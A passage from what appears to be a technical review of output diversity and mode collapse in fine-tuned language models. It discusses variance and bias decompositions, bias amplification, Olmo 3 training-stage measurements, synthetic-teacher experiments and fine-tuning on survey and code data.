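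Variance and squared bias cannot be negative, so they never lower R. Alignment is positive when the models tend to give too much probability to answers that are already common, and negative when they tend to give too much to uncommon ones.

| Models trained on the forum | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected collision probability | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies ten random answers | 0.046 | 0 | 0 | 0.586 | 1.09 |
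| All give 80/15/5 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.110 | 0.665 | 1.23 |
| All give 55/25/20 | 0 | 0.035 | −0.170 | 0.405 | 0.75 |

Models that copy ten answers are right on average and differ only by chance, so all their excess is variance. Models that consistently give 55/25/20 are too varied because their negative alignment outweighs their squared bias.

A model can end up in that position because of its starting point. Before fine-tuning, alignment is positive if an answer from the model matches an answer from the source more often than two answers from the source match each other. Two answers from the forum match 54% of the time. A model that spreads its answers evenly over A, B and C matches the forum only a third of the time, so its alignment is negative, as is that of a model that starts with the public's 40/35/25 split. If fine-tuning moves either model only part of the way towards the forum's shares,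 its answers will still be too varied. A model that starts by always answering A matches the forum 70% of the time, so its alignment is positive, and partial training leaves its answers too uniform.

### How a low penalty limits the error

More data should eventually remove both kinds of error. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's collision probability differs from the source's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the source to the model. Their proof treats a collision as a property of pairs of answers, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between the model's and the source's distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. That divergence is twice the divergence for single answers, so the factors of 2 cancel.

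The divergence is the part of the average penalty that exceeds the source's entropy, so a sufficiently low penalty rules out severe mode collapse. If a model's average penalty on the forum's question is 0.01 above the minimum, its collision probability must be within 0.1 of the forum's, so R lies between about 0.81 and 1.19. The penalty must be measured on new answers from the same source, because a model can achieve a very low penalty on its own training examples by memorising them. A low penalty on forum posts also doesn't show how closely the model's answers match the public's.

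The limit is much weaker for open-ended questions. With 1,000 equally likely answers, an excess penalty of 0.01 allows a collision probability of 0.101, or an R of 101. Longer responses weaken the limit further because the excess adds up across tokens. A 100-token response with an average excess of 0.01 per token has a total excess of 1, and the theorem then allows any collision probability. The theorem can therefore give useful guarantees for survey answers but rarely for essays or programs, where evidence that more data helps has to come from experiments.

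### Two artificial languages

To measure the three terms directly, Skobelev and colleagues made up two languages in which they knew the exact probability of every token given the previous 16. For each language, they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. Every model had its own random data, so they could see how much the results varied between runs.

The models for one language, which had 1,024 tokens, started from random parameters. Their probabilities were initially so spread out that R was only about 0.24. After training on 32,000 sequences, the smallest amount tested, the models were still too varied because the negative alignment outweighed the other terms. Alignment stayed negative at every dataset size, but at most of the larger sizes variance and squared bias outweighed it, and the models were not varied enough.

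The other language had 50,000 tokens. Before fine-tuning on it, Skobelev and colleagues trained each model to favour 32 of its most common tokens, which gave a starting R of about 5.2. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, R was still about 4.5, but alignment was already negative by then, and variance alone contributed about 3.9. Alignment became positive only between roughly 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and it never accounted for more than 31% of the excess. Most of the excess therefore came from variance and squared bias, even though the models started with a strong preference for common tokens.

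The two sets of models differed in size and language as well as in their starting probabilities, so comparing them cannot show how much the starting probabilities mattered. But it does show that a model's initial tendency is a poor predictor of the direction of its error after training. In both languages, the variety of the models' outputs moved towards the correct level as the datasets grew. The same team also found this with survey answers and computer programs.

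### Variety that comes from mistakes

Base models can also become too varied as they write. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' own text with their average penalty on human text. The two should be equal if a model's uncertainty is appropriate. In base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, entropy was too high and rose as the text grew longer, while the penalty on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

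One explanation is that a model has to give a little probability to each of a huge number of rare tokens. Sampling eventually picks one of them. The model then has to continue from unfamiliar text, so its probabilities spread out and more odd tokens follow. Larger models were not much better at avoiding this when writing prose. If error falls with more data at the rate Cao and colleagues take as typical, reducing it tenfold would require about ten billion times as much data.

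Much of this extra variety is incoherence, and developers commonly lower the temperature to remove it. But a lower temperature also suppresses answers B and C. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced entropy while increasing the penalty on human text, so the models became worse at covering what people write. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. The tests used finished models, so they cannot show how much of that change came from SFT.

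### Learning the majority first

A model may also learn frequent patterns before rare ones, so that its errors depend on when training stops. Researchers first examined this problem in classifiers, which assign a label to each input, and called it bias amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier case in which the person cooking in a set of images was twice as likely to be a woman as a man. A model trained on those images was five times as likely to predict a woman as a man.

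Some amplification is unavoidable when a classifier has to pick one label. If three-quarters of cases belong to one class and the available information barely separates the classes, a classifier is most accurate when it chooses the larger class nearly every time. Leino and colleagues calculate that even a perfect classifier would do this. Its labels can be far more one-sided than the data even when its probabilities are correct. Greedy decoding has the same effect on a language model.

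They also identified an avoidable kind of amplification. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, repeatedly changes each parameter by a small amount in the direction that lowers the penalty. When data were scarce, gradient descent gave too much weight to features that were only weakly related to the label. If most of those features pointed to the same class, the classifier predicted that class too often, even when both classes were equally common. More training data reduced the effect.

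Stopping training early can exaggerate or understate a bias, depending on what is easy to recognise. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other. Early in training, their classifiers relied on the inversion, which was easy to detect, and exaggerated its connection with the class. This exaggeration faded as the classifiers learned to recognise the objects. When the task was instead to predict whether an image was inverted, the classifiers understated the connection early in training.

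*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) provides a more general theory. It divides the training penalty into one part from the majority's examples and another from the minority's. It assumes that the minority's part has little influence on the direction of training anywhere, because the group is small or its examples vary little. It also assumes that the majority's penalty curves clearly around its lowest points and has no flat valleys. Under these conditions, every solution that takes everyone into account is very close to one that ignores the minority. Almost everywhere else, a step that lowers the total penalty also lowers the majority's.

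An example with one parameter shows why this causes a delay. Suppose the majority's penalty is lowest at 0 and the minority's is lowest at 1, but the minority has only a hundredth of the weight. The best compromise is then about 0.01. Starting from −2 with a typical small step size, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, the majority's best value. It takes roughly 230 more to cover 90% of the remaining distance to the compromise, because the slope is now very shallow.

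Real networks showed similar delays. Bachoc and colleagues trained image classifiers after removing 99% of the pictures in one of ten classes. A small network needed 5.5 times as many passes over the data to reach 90% accuracy on that class as to reach 90% overall. The largest network needed about 2.5 times as many. There was no delay when the researchers kept 80% of the class's pictures. The networks eventually learned the rare class in every case, so this mechanism explains why a model might neglect a minority early in training, but not why it would do so permanently.

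### What carries over to text

The theory applies less directly to a single question with several answers. Pictures of a rare class look different from pictures of common classes, so a good classifier can label both correctly. On the forum, members give different answers to the same prompt, and nothing in the prompt shows who is replying. The model only has to learn how common each answer is. If it starts by answering A half the time, the training updates described earlier raise that share towards 70% and, with small enough steps, no higher, so stopping early would leave A too rare.

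A model can favour the most frequent answer even when the prompt describes the person answering. If 90% of a forum's members are over 40 and all answer A, while the younger 10% all answer C, a partly trained model might learn the overall 90/10 split without learning that age matters. Its sampled answers would match the forum's overall shares, but it would answer A 90% of the time when asked to reply as a younger member. With greedy decoding, it would answer A for every member. Checking only the overall shares would miss the first problem, so studies of simulated respondents need to compare answers within each group.

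Plain gradient descent learns slowly from rare examples because it makes small changes where the slope is shallow. Developers usually train language models with methods such as AdamW, which rescale the changes. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) argues that this rescaling is one reason such methods work better than plain gradient descent on text, where rare tokens make up a large share of the data.

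In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier theory to simplified versions of these methods. They calculated upper limits on how long training can run before any minority starts to gain at the majority's expense. When the minority's influence is ten times weaker, the limit becomes about 100 times longer for plain gradient descent but only about ten times longer for the method that resembles AdamW. Upper limits cannot prove that one method is always faster, but an experiment also favoured AdamW. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, the penalty on the rarest 5% of tokens kept rising under plain gradient descent, but under AdamW it rose at first and then fell. The penalty on the other tokens fell steadily under both methods. But in the image experiments by Bachoc and colleagues, preliminary runs with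 AdamW still showed a similar relative delay for the minority.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that language models learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports the same order for frequent and infrequent data. But rare tokens differ from minority answers. An unusual surname may be the only correct way to continue a sentence, and an unpopular opinion can consist entirely of common words. These results make it plausible that models learn minority views late, but they do not test it.

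The theory's assumption about flat valleys is also doubtful for fine-tuning. Bachoc and colleagues point out that a small penalty on large parameters, known as weight decay, generally makes the assumption hold. Skobelev and colleagues turned weight decay off when they fine-tuned models on survey answers, and large networks trained without it may well have flat directions.

Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training so that a model has time to learn about minorities, but this can backfire when the fine-tuning set is narrow. More passes over the answers of 20 writers will bring the model closer to those 20 people. If the model still gives some answers from pretraining that none of the writers would give, longer training could remove those answers. Longer training is more likely to help when the minority is in the data and the model has not yet learned to recognise it.

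## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

By changing the fine-tuning data, researchers can try to separate the data's effect on output variety from the effect of the model's starting tendencies. Three teams have done versions of this, and two seem to contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues tie the loss of variety to the content of the fine-tuning data, while Fortier and colleagues argue that the loss was already present before fine-tuning. Much of the disagreement comes from how much data each team used and what it asked the models to do.

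### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues could measure output diversity at 13 points in Olmo 3's training because its developers released checkpoints from every training stage. They tested the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six versions of RL-Zero, a third line that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that ranged from summarising news to writing stories. The main score was the average embedding distance between replies to the same prompt.

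| Change in variety of meaning, in points (base model = 100) | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

In Think, which learned from two teachers, nearly all of the loss of variety happened during SFT. Instruct, which had a wider set of sources, lost much of its variety later, during preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's preferred and rejected responses were both already close to the model's usual answer, so preference tuning had little variety left to remove. Instruct still gave some unusual replies after SFT, and preference tuning made them rarer. On this account, the SFT data determine when variety falls but not how far, so adding teachers might only delay the loss.

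That account needs a direct test, because the two lines also used different preference data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports adding multi-turn conversations to Instruct's preference data and adjusting response lengths to encourage brevity. Some of Instruct's 23-point fall could come from those changes.

The 24-point gap between the lines after SFT is also an average over very different tasks. The gap was widest on news summaries and on tasks where answers are right or wrong. On a test built around common misconceptions, Think lost 66% of the base model's variety and Instruct lost 8%. On algebra problems, the losses were 63% and 10%. The wider sources made little difference on the four tasks with open-ended prompts, which have the most legitimate answers. These tasks covered general instructions, story ideas, conversations about values, and difficult requests from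 real users. Averaged over the four, Think lost 60% and Instruct 56%, though Instruct lost more than Think on the real users' requests.

Conversations about values from the PRISM collection showed some of the steepest losses of diversity. The average distance between replies was 0.41 for the base model. After SFT it was 0.10 in Think and 0.14 in Instruct, and both lines ended at 0.09, a loss of 78%. For 16 replies, the Vendi score, which estimates how many are effectively distinct, fell from 4.6 for the base model to 1.6 for both finished models. The training data had no measurable overlap with the PRISM prompts, so memorised answers are an unlikely cause. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished models' replies to the base model's more than 90% of the time. Some of the lost variety was therefore probably bad writing, but it is unknown how much was legitimate disagreement.

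### Where the Instruct line began

Instruct started from the SFT version of Think, so its 38% loss of variety is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first round, with two teachers, cut variety to 38% of the base model's, and the second raised it to 62%.

The same network's output became more varied when its training examples changed, which could be better evidence for the importance of data than a comparison of two separate model lines. But the second round also changed the format, since Think writes out long reasoning before it answers and Instruct does not. Karouzos and colleagues also tested Think with its reasoning switched off, and after SFT it kept about 46% of the base model's variety on average. A third of the apparent recovery could therefore come from dropping the reasoning. On the four open-ended tasks, Think without reasoning had lost 56%, the same as Instruct. This comparison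 is imperfect too, because Think was not trained to answer without reasoning, and the resulting mistakes may add some variety. Still, it provides no evidence that the wider data restored any variety on open-ended prompts.

A cleaner experiment would train the base model directly on each set of examples. This is practical, and *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) describes a similar case, fine-tuning the smaller Olmo 3 base model on a mixture of about 2.15 million examples based on the Instruct set, without a Think stage beforehand or preference tuning afterward.

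Ettinger and colleagues replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in the Instruct set with new ones from GPT-4.1. A dataset assembled from many collections can therefore contain text from fewer models than the list of collections suggests.

A more basic gap in the evidence is that every model compared was a version of Olmo 3, so the results do not show how varied the teachers' own replies were. If QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each gave nearly the same reply all 16 times, Think may have copied them accurately, and its loss of diversity would be source bias. If their replies were more varied than Think's, some of the loss would be sharpening. Karouzos and colleagues favour accurate copying, and suggest that the teachers' related training histories limited the range of their replies. Sampling both teachers on the same prompts would test this.

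### Suppressed reasoning and reinforcement learning

Writing out reasoning might narrow a model's answers by leading each reply along a similar path, so Karouzos and colleagues tested whether switching it off would restore variety. In the Think model after SFT, this raised the average distance on the conversations about values only from 0.10 to 0.11. On most mathematics and programming tasks, variety stayed about the same or fell. Accuracy on algebra dropped from 76% to 56%. The researchers conclude that training had built the narrowing into the network's parameters.

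News summaries fit the general conclusion less well than mathematics, code and opinions do. On one set of articles, switching off the reasoning raised the distance from 0.08 to 0.25, close to the base model's 0.28. However, the judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 97% of the time with reasoning and only 56% without it, so some of the recovered variety was probably error.

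The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because they had not changed much in other ways either. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and the judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's. The type of reward made some difference. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while one rewarded for working code kept 88%. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so the reward for code may leave less room for alternatives.

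### Lost errors and lost answers

The share of narrowing that came from losing valid answers rather than mistakes varied as much across the other tasks as between the two discussed earlier. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the narrowing remained among correct replies. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the narrowing came from removing faulty programs. However, the base model solved few of those problems, so there were few correct programs to compare.

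Fine-tuning on a wider set of sources did not reliably preserve variety among valid answers. On school mathematics, the average distance between correct replies was 0.05 for the finished Think model and 0.07 for Instruct. On formatting instructions, it was 0.19 for Think and 0.16 for Instruct.

The loss of variety makes majority voting less useful. This common way to improve accuracy takes the most frequent of several sampled answers, so it works only if the samples differ. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's score on school mathematics from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's score by less than half a point, but Think already scored 93% and had less room to improve. An RL-Zero model and Think without reasoning allow a fairer comparison, because each solved about 49% of the algebra problems on the first attempt. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think without reasoning,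 which had about half as much variety among its correct answers.

Voting can also make wrong answers more frequent. On the test of misconceptions, it reduced the finished Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on the misconception that the question was designed to expose. The base model's score fell by a similar amount, so fine-tuning did not create the problem. But when a model repeats the misconception, fewer of its samples contain the right answer, which a user might otherwise notice.

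### One synthetic source or four

The Olmo 3 lines differ in prompts, format and later training as well as in who wrote the examples. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, kept the questions the same and changed only who answered them. They started from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with responses written by people, and set aside a tenth for testing. They then had language models write new responses to the remaining 13,500 questions. One Llama 3.1 model wrote all the responses in the single-source version, while Llama and three models from other developers each wrote a quarter of them in the multi-source version. They repeated this with small, medium and large models as writers.

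They then fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 chat models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the different versions and on the original human responses. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and trains only those, so it takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. They calculated the original chat model's perplexity on the fine-tuned model's output, which is low when the output is close to what the original model would have written. They also calculated the fine-tuned model's perplexity on held-out human responses, which is low when the model predicts human writing well. A separate score measured repetition of words and phrases within each reply, with 100 meaning no repetition.

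| Model and fine-tuning data | Original model's perplexity on the output | Perplexity on human text | Word variety within a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.12 |
| 8B, one small model | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.08 |
| 8B, four small models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.49 |
| 8B, people | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.55 |
| 70B, no further training | 1.20 | 5.94 | 78.11 |
| 70B, one medium model | 1.15 | 5.86 | 75.80 |
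| 70B, four medium models | 1.26 | 4.42 | 77.35 |
| 70B, people | 2.41 | 3.68 | 80.56 |

Adding sources most clearly improved the prediction of human text. The 8B model got worse at this after fine-tuning on one model's output and better after fine-tuning on output from four. The 70B model also did better with four sources than with one, whichever size of model wrote the data. Fine-tuning on human responses worked best, as expected, since the test used human responses from the same collection.

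Fine-tuning on four sources instead of one increased word variety slightly, by 1.2 to 2.4 points, and only two of the four comparisons were statistically significant. For repetition across different replies, using four sources improved the 70B model's score by 1 to 4 points but made the 8B model slightly more repetitive. Variety of meaning barely changed. For the 8B model, it was 0.957 with one source, 0.953 with four and 0.968 with human data, and none of the differences was significant.

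These scores are little help in judging whether a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question. Schaffelder and Gatt compared replies to different questions, so a model could answer each question in only one way and still score about 0.95 for variety of meaning, because questions about cooking and tennis have different answers. Adding sources increased variety of words but not of meaning, and neither result shows whether the number of sources affects mode collapse.

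Another problem with the single-source condition is that the source was always a Llama model. The 8B model in that condition was learning from its own output. Before any fine-tuning, its median perplexity was 1.32 on its own responses, 2.60 on those of the other small models and 7.04 on human ones. Learning from three other models was bound to change it more than learning from itself. To isolate the effect of the number of sources, an experiment would also need single-source datasets written entirely by each of the other models. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of source diversity from that of mixing models with different styles and training.

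They also measured the training data, which allows a comparison with the source that the Olmo 3 study lacks. The 8B model scored 75.1 for word variety before training. The responses by the four small models averaged 82.3, and the model trained on them scored 75.5. The human responses scored 89.2, and the model trained on those scored 76.6. Both trained models scored well below their source but slightly closer to it than before training, so incomplete learning is a simpler explanation than sharpening. LoRA may have limited how far they moved. Length also complicates the comparison, because the human responses averaged 79 tokens and the synthetic ones 243, and longer replies have more room for repetition.

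The same models also judged news summaries. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model favoured its own summaries over other writers' by 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Training on one source reduced this preference to 0.19, training on four reduced it to 0.16, and training on human responses removed it. If a developer used a judge that favours its own writing to choose training data, the next model's data would come from a narrower source.

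### One metaphor in a thousand examples

Fortier and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale to follow the effect of a single example. They took 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of instructions and responses, and added 30 requests for metaphors with answers in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 covered the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected for those topics. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the combined set, mostly with LoRA, and asked it for 100 metaphors on each test topic.

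Even without an example to copy, the model often repeated the same image for a topic. The most common image for each topic made up 39% of the answers on average. The model usually described time as a river and nostalgia as a photograph. Raising the temperature to 1.2 reduced the average to 28%, but the most common images stayed the same.

The researchers next added one metaphor for each of the five topics to the fine-tuning data, worded as a reply to the exact prompt used in the test. When the added image was already the model's most common one for that topic, it rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it was the sixth most common, it appeared in only 1% to 12%. Food images, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake, never became common. Because training made repeated passes over the data, the model had been trained on each added example 14 times by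 the point at which they tested it.

The food images, one per topic, apparently still made the leading image less common. When Fortier and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters, no answer used the food images, but the leading image's share fell from 43% to 26% on average across the five topics. For nostalgia, the photograph fell from 79% to 32%. With LoRA, the average fell less, from 39% to 32%. A smaller share for the leading image doesn't prove that the answers as a whole became more varied, and random differences between training runs could explain part of the fall. Still, the result counts against Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that diversifying the data might not directly help.

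Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to change the outcome. They made up less than 1% of the training set, but they were its only metaphors about time. Fortier and colleagues tested repetition only on that topic, so the number of copies needed for other topics, or when the data also contain competing answers, is unknown.

### Convergence before fine-tuning

If the favourites come from pretraining, a base model should show them too. But base models do not reliably answer requests, so the result depends on how the prompt begins. Fortier and colleagues tried three openings on the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3. The first introduced a metaphor about the topic, the second listed three familiar metaphors first, and the third began with "Sure! Happy to help."

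Answers varied most with the plain opening, after which Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. They varied least with the assistant's phrase. Llama then compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called time a thief in 85% and 76%. Answers on other topics were less uniform. The most common image for hope made up about a third of each model's answers, and Qwen3's most common image for nostalgia made up only 16%.

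The variety of Llama's answers also depended on the example metaphors it was given. When the examples were three well-known metaphors, such as a rollercoaster and a storm, Llama used the river in 82% of its answers, the thief in 17%, and other images in 1%. When they were three less conventional ones, such as a library and a kettle, it used the river in 27% of its answers and 26 other images in a combined 71%. A base model therefore has no single level of variety to compare fine-tuned models with.

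Fine-tuning can also change which image a model uses most often for a topic. When Llama was fine-tuned on the thousand examples, its leading image stayed the same as in the base version with the assistant's phrase for time and doubt, but changed for the other three topics. Nostalgia went from a time machine to a photograph, language from a bridge to a map, and hope from a light to a compass. Olmo 3's base model most often compared time to a thief, but all six examples that Fortier and colleagues print from its fine-tuned versions compare time to a river. Fine-tuning therefore seems able to change which of several images from pretraining is most common, not just expose one existing tendency.

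They also measured how similar replies were after SFT and after each later training stage, using 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model, average similarity was 0.79 after SFT, 0.82 after preference tuning and 0.83 at the end. Later training mostly preserved the ranking of prompts by similarity, which they take as a sign that convergence may come before fine-tuning. But they left out the base model because it would have needed different prompts to give coherent replies, so the scores don't show whether SFT caused the convergence or it already existed. Later training had a larger effect on the smaller model from another open family, Tülu 3, where preference tuning raised similarity from 0.71 to 0.80.

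### Cause or exposure

| | Karouzos and colleagues | Schaffelder and Gatt | Fortier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Olmo 3 base, but Instruct began from Think | Llama 3.1 chat models | Llama 3.1 base |
| SFT examples | About 2.3 million for Think | About 13,500 | Just under 1,000 |
| Difference in data | Teachers, prompts and format | One model, four models or people as writers | One metaphor per topic, or several copies |
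| Replies compared | 16 to the same prompt | One to each of many prompts | 100 to the same prompt |

In this dispute, Karouzos and colleagues measured how widely a model's replies spread, while Fortier and colleagues tested whether training could teach a model a particular new answer. Fine-tuning data can reduce the spread without teaching the model a new answer. In the full fine-tuning runs, one extra example raised the share of metaphors that used a river from 57% to 90%. If every other image were rare, the chance that two metaphors match would rise from about 0.32 to 0.81. The preference for the river came from pretraining, but the added example caused most of the repetition. In this case, the effect that Fortier and colleagues call amplification is a loss of variety that depends on the fine-tuning data.

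The size of Fortier and colleagues' training set also limits how far their failure to install the sandwich can generalise. Think's training set was more than 2,000 times as large, so it could repeat a pattern far more often than installing the sandwich would require. Fortier and colleagues point out that real training sets would more often reinforce patterns the base model already has. That seems likely when the teachers learned from web text similar to the base model's, but less likely when the data comes from a small community with unusual views.

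A base model's sensitivity to its prompt suggests another way both sides could be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model continues a prompt in the voice of a chat assistant 10% of the time and in other voices the rest of the time. It compares time to a river in 87% of its answers as an assistant and 20% of its answers in other voices, so the river appears in about 27% of answers overall. Fine-tuning that makes the model always write as an assistant would raise this to 87% without changing its preferences within any voice. The assistant voice would already have favored the river before fine-tuning, but the data would have made the model use that voice in every answer. Examples in a wider range of voices might have prevented this. The results with different openings are what we would expect if something like this happens.

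The idea that convergence comes from ordinary human text is harder to support. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into the last part of Olmo 3's base training, so the model had already seen material that resembles fine-tuning data. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. They did not analyse the pretraining text in detail, but they found in their first checks that an image's frequency in that text does not by itself predict convergence.

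There is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model give its existing favourite answers much more often, and that enough repetition in the data can add new favourites. The evidence is much weaker on whether adding more teacher models keeps a model's answers to the same question varied. In Olmo 3, the wider sources showed almost no advantage on open-ended prompts, and Schaffelder and Gatt did not compare repeated answers to one question. A decisive experiment would fine-tune fresh copies of one base model on equal numbers of replies from one, two, four and eight teachers, using every teacher alone as well as in combination. Each teacher and each new model would then be sampled many times on the same open-ended prompts. If the new models' answers were as varied as their teachers', the loss of variety would come from the teachers, whereas less varied answers would mean that fine-tuning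 had reduced variety further.

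## Fine-tuning on the answers of real groups of people

Surveys and behavioural experiments record how varied people's answers to the same question are, so researchers can compare a fine-tuned model with the people it learned from. The studies of teacher models mostly lacked such a record of their source's answers. In most experiments that fine-tuned models on survey or behavioural data, the models' answers became more varied. Models trained on posts from online communities took on the communities' slant, but researchers have rarely measured how much those models' answers to a single question vary.

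### Three opinion surveys

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three surveys. The General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies cover the United States. The World Values Survey covers many countries, of which they used 22. Each training example was one person's answer to one question. The prompt described the person's demographic group, gave the question with lettered options and asked for a single letter.

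They compared the models with people inside each demographic group. On the General Social Survey, a group consisted of people of the same age bracket, sex, race, region and education level who answered in the same decade. This is a stricter test than comparing whole populations, which can miss errors within groups. The test covered every combination of question and group with at least 60 answers, which gave 18,270 combinations on the General Social Survey and about 8,000 on each of the others.

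| Median R, before fine-tuning → after training on all the data | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 |

Fine-tuning on small training sets sometimes made the models' answers less varied. Qwen3.5-2B started with about the right variety, but early fine-tuning raised its median R to 2.22 on the General Social Survey and to between 1.3 and 1.4 on the other two surveys. Qwen3.5-4B was already too uniform on the election survey, where its median R rose from 1.77 to 1.97 before improving. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, every median R stayed within 10% of 1.

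The General Social Survey data had 376 questions, so three thousand examples is only about eight answers per question, and far less than one for each combination of question and group. That is too few for the models to have learned each group's shares separately. They probably learned something more general, such as how divided people tend to be on questions of this kind. Learning which answers people give took more examples, and the models' answer shares kept getting closer to the human ones as the training sets grew into the millions.

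The typical gap between the model's and the people's collision probabilities, ignoring its direction, fell from between 0.07 and 0.63 before fine-tuning to between 0.02 and 0.03 after training on all the data. The median R of 1 therefore does not seem to come from large errors in opposite directions, with answers too uniform on half the questions and too varied on the other half.

The source and target populations in this experiment were the same people. Skobelev and colleagues did not weight the answers to match national populations, so the models learned to resemble whoever took part in the surveys. The results are good evidence that plain SFT need not sharpen a source's answers, but they don't show what happens when the source is much narrower than the target.

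### Programs written by people

The same team repeated the experiment with CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming-contest problems. They fine-tuned the four models on Python programs that the contest sites had accepted, then had each model write 32 programs for each of 2,647 problems. They scored the programs' similarity with the structural edit measure described earlier.

| Model | Median R before | Median R after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
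|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |

Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models produced programs that were more varied than people's. Fine-tuning made their programs less varied and made both Gemma models' programs more varied. All four models ended closer to the human level, as the theory predicts when a model learns its source better.

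However, the excess variety of the Qwen models may not have been useful. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python to be counted, so some of their variety probably came from mistakes. Qwen3.5-4B also writes out its reasoning by default, and the researchers stopped every reply at 1,024 tokens, so many of its replies may have ended before the program was complete. Its starting figure comes from only the 986 problems with at least two valid programs both before and after fine-tuning.

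In the human reference, Skobelev and colleagues kept several accepted revisions by the same programmer as separate solutions, and near-identical revisions would make people's solutions look less varied than they are. They also split the training and test data by solution rather than by problem, so the models had usually seen other solutions to the test problems. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn how varied the solutions to familiar problems are, but it does not test whether they can do this for new problems.

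### A pilot study's worth of people

Few researchers have thousands of answers, so Wang and colleagues asked whether data from a small pilot study is enough to make simulated participants more realistic. They used an experiment whose data was not public, so GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have seen the results. In it, 929 American adults played robbers choosing between two beaches where a queen kept treasure. The queen announced new security measures, but her announcement could be false. Each participant gave the percentage chance that the measures were at the first beach only, the second only, or both. They then chose a beach to rob or called off the robbery.

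The experiment had eight conditions, which differed in the announcement and in how much the queen valued each treasure. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of GPT-4.1, each on a quarter of the participants from one, four or all eight conditions, so the versions trained on one condition used only about 30 people. They drew participants at random for three versions and in equal numbers from each ethnic group, as far as the data allowed, for the other three. They then simulated all 929 participants with each version and repeated the original study's regressions, which relate beliefs and circumstances to decisions.

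| Training data | Distinct sets of beliefs | Significant regression results recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 2 of 8 |
| One condition, random | 374 | 0 of 13 |
| One condition, balanced | 244 | 5 of 13 |
| Four conditions, random | 291 | 9 of 13 |
| Four conditions, balanced | 278 | 10 of 13 |
| Eight conditions, random | 308 | 7 of 13 |
| Eight conditions, balanced | 338 | 9 of 13 |
| Real participants | 340 | |

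(Untuned GPT-4.1 never called off the robbery, so some of the regressions were impossible to run on its answers.)

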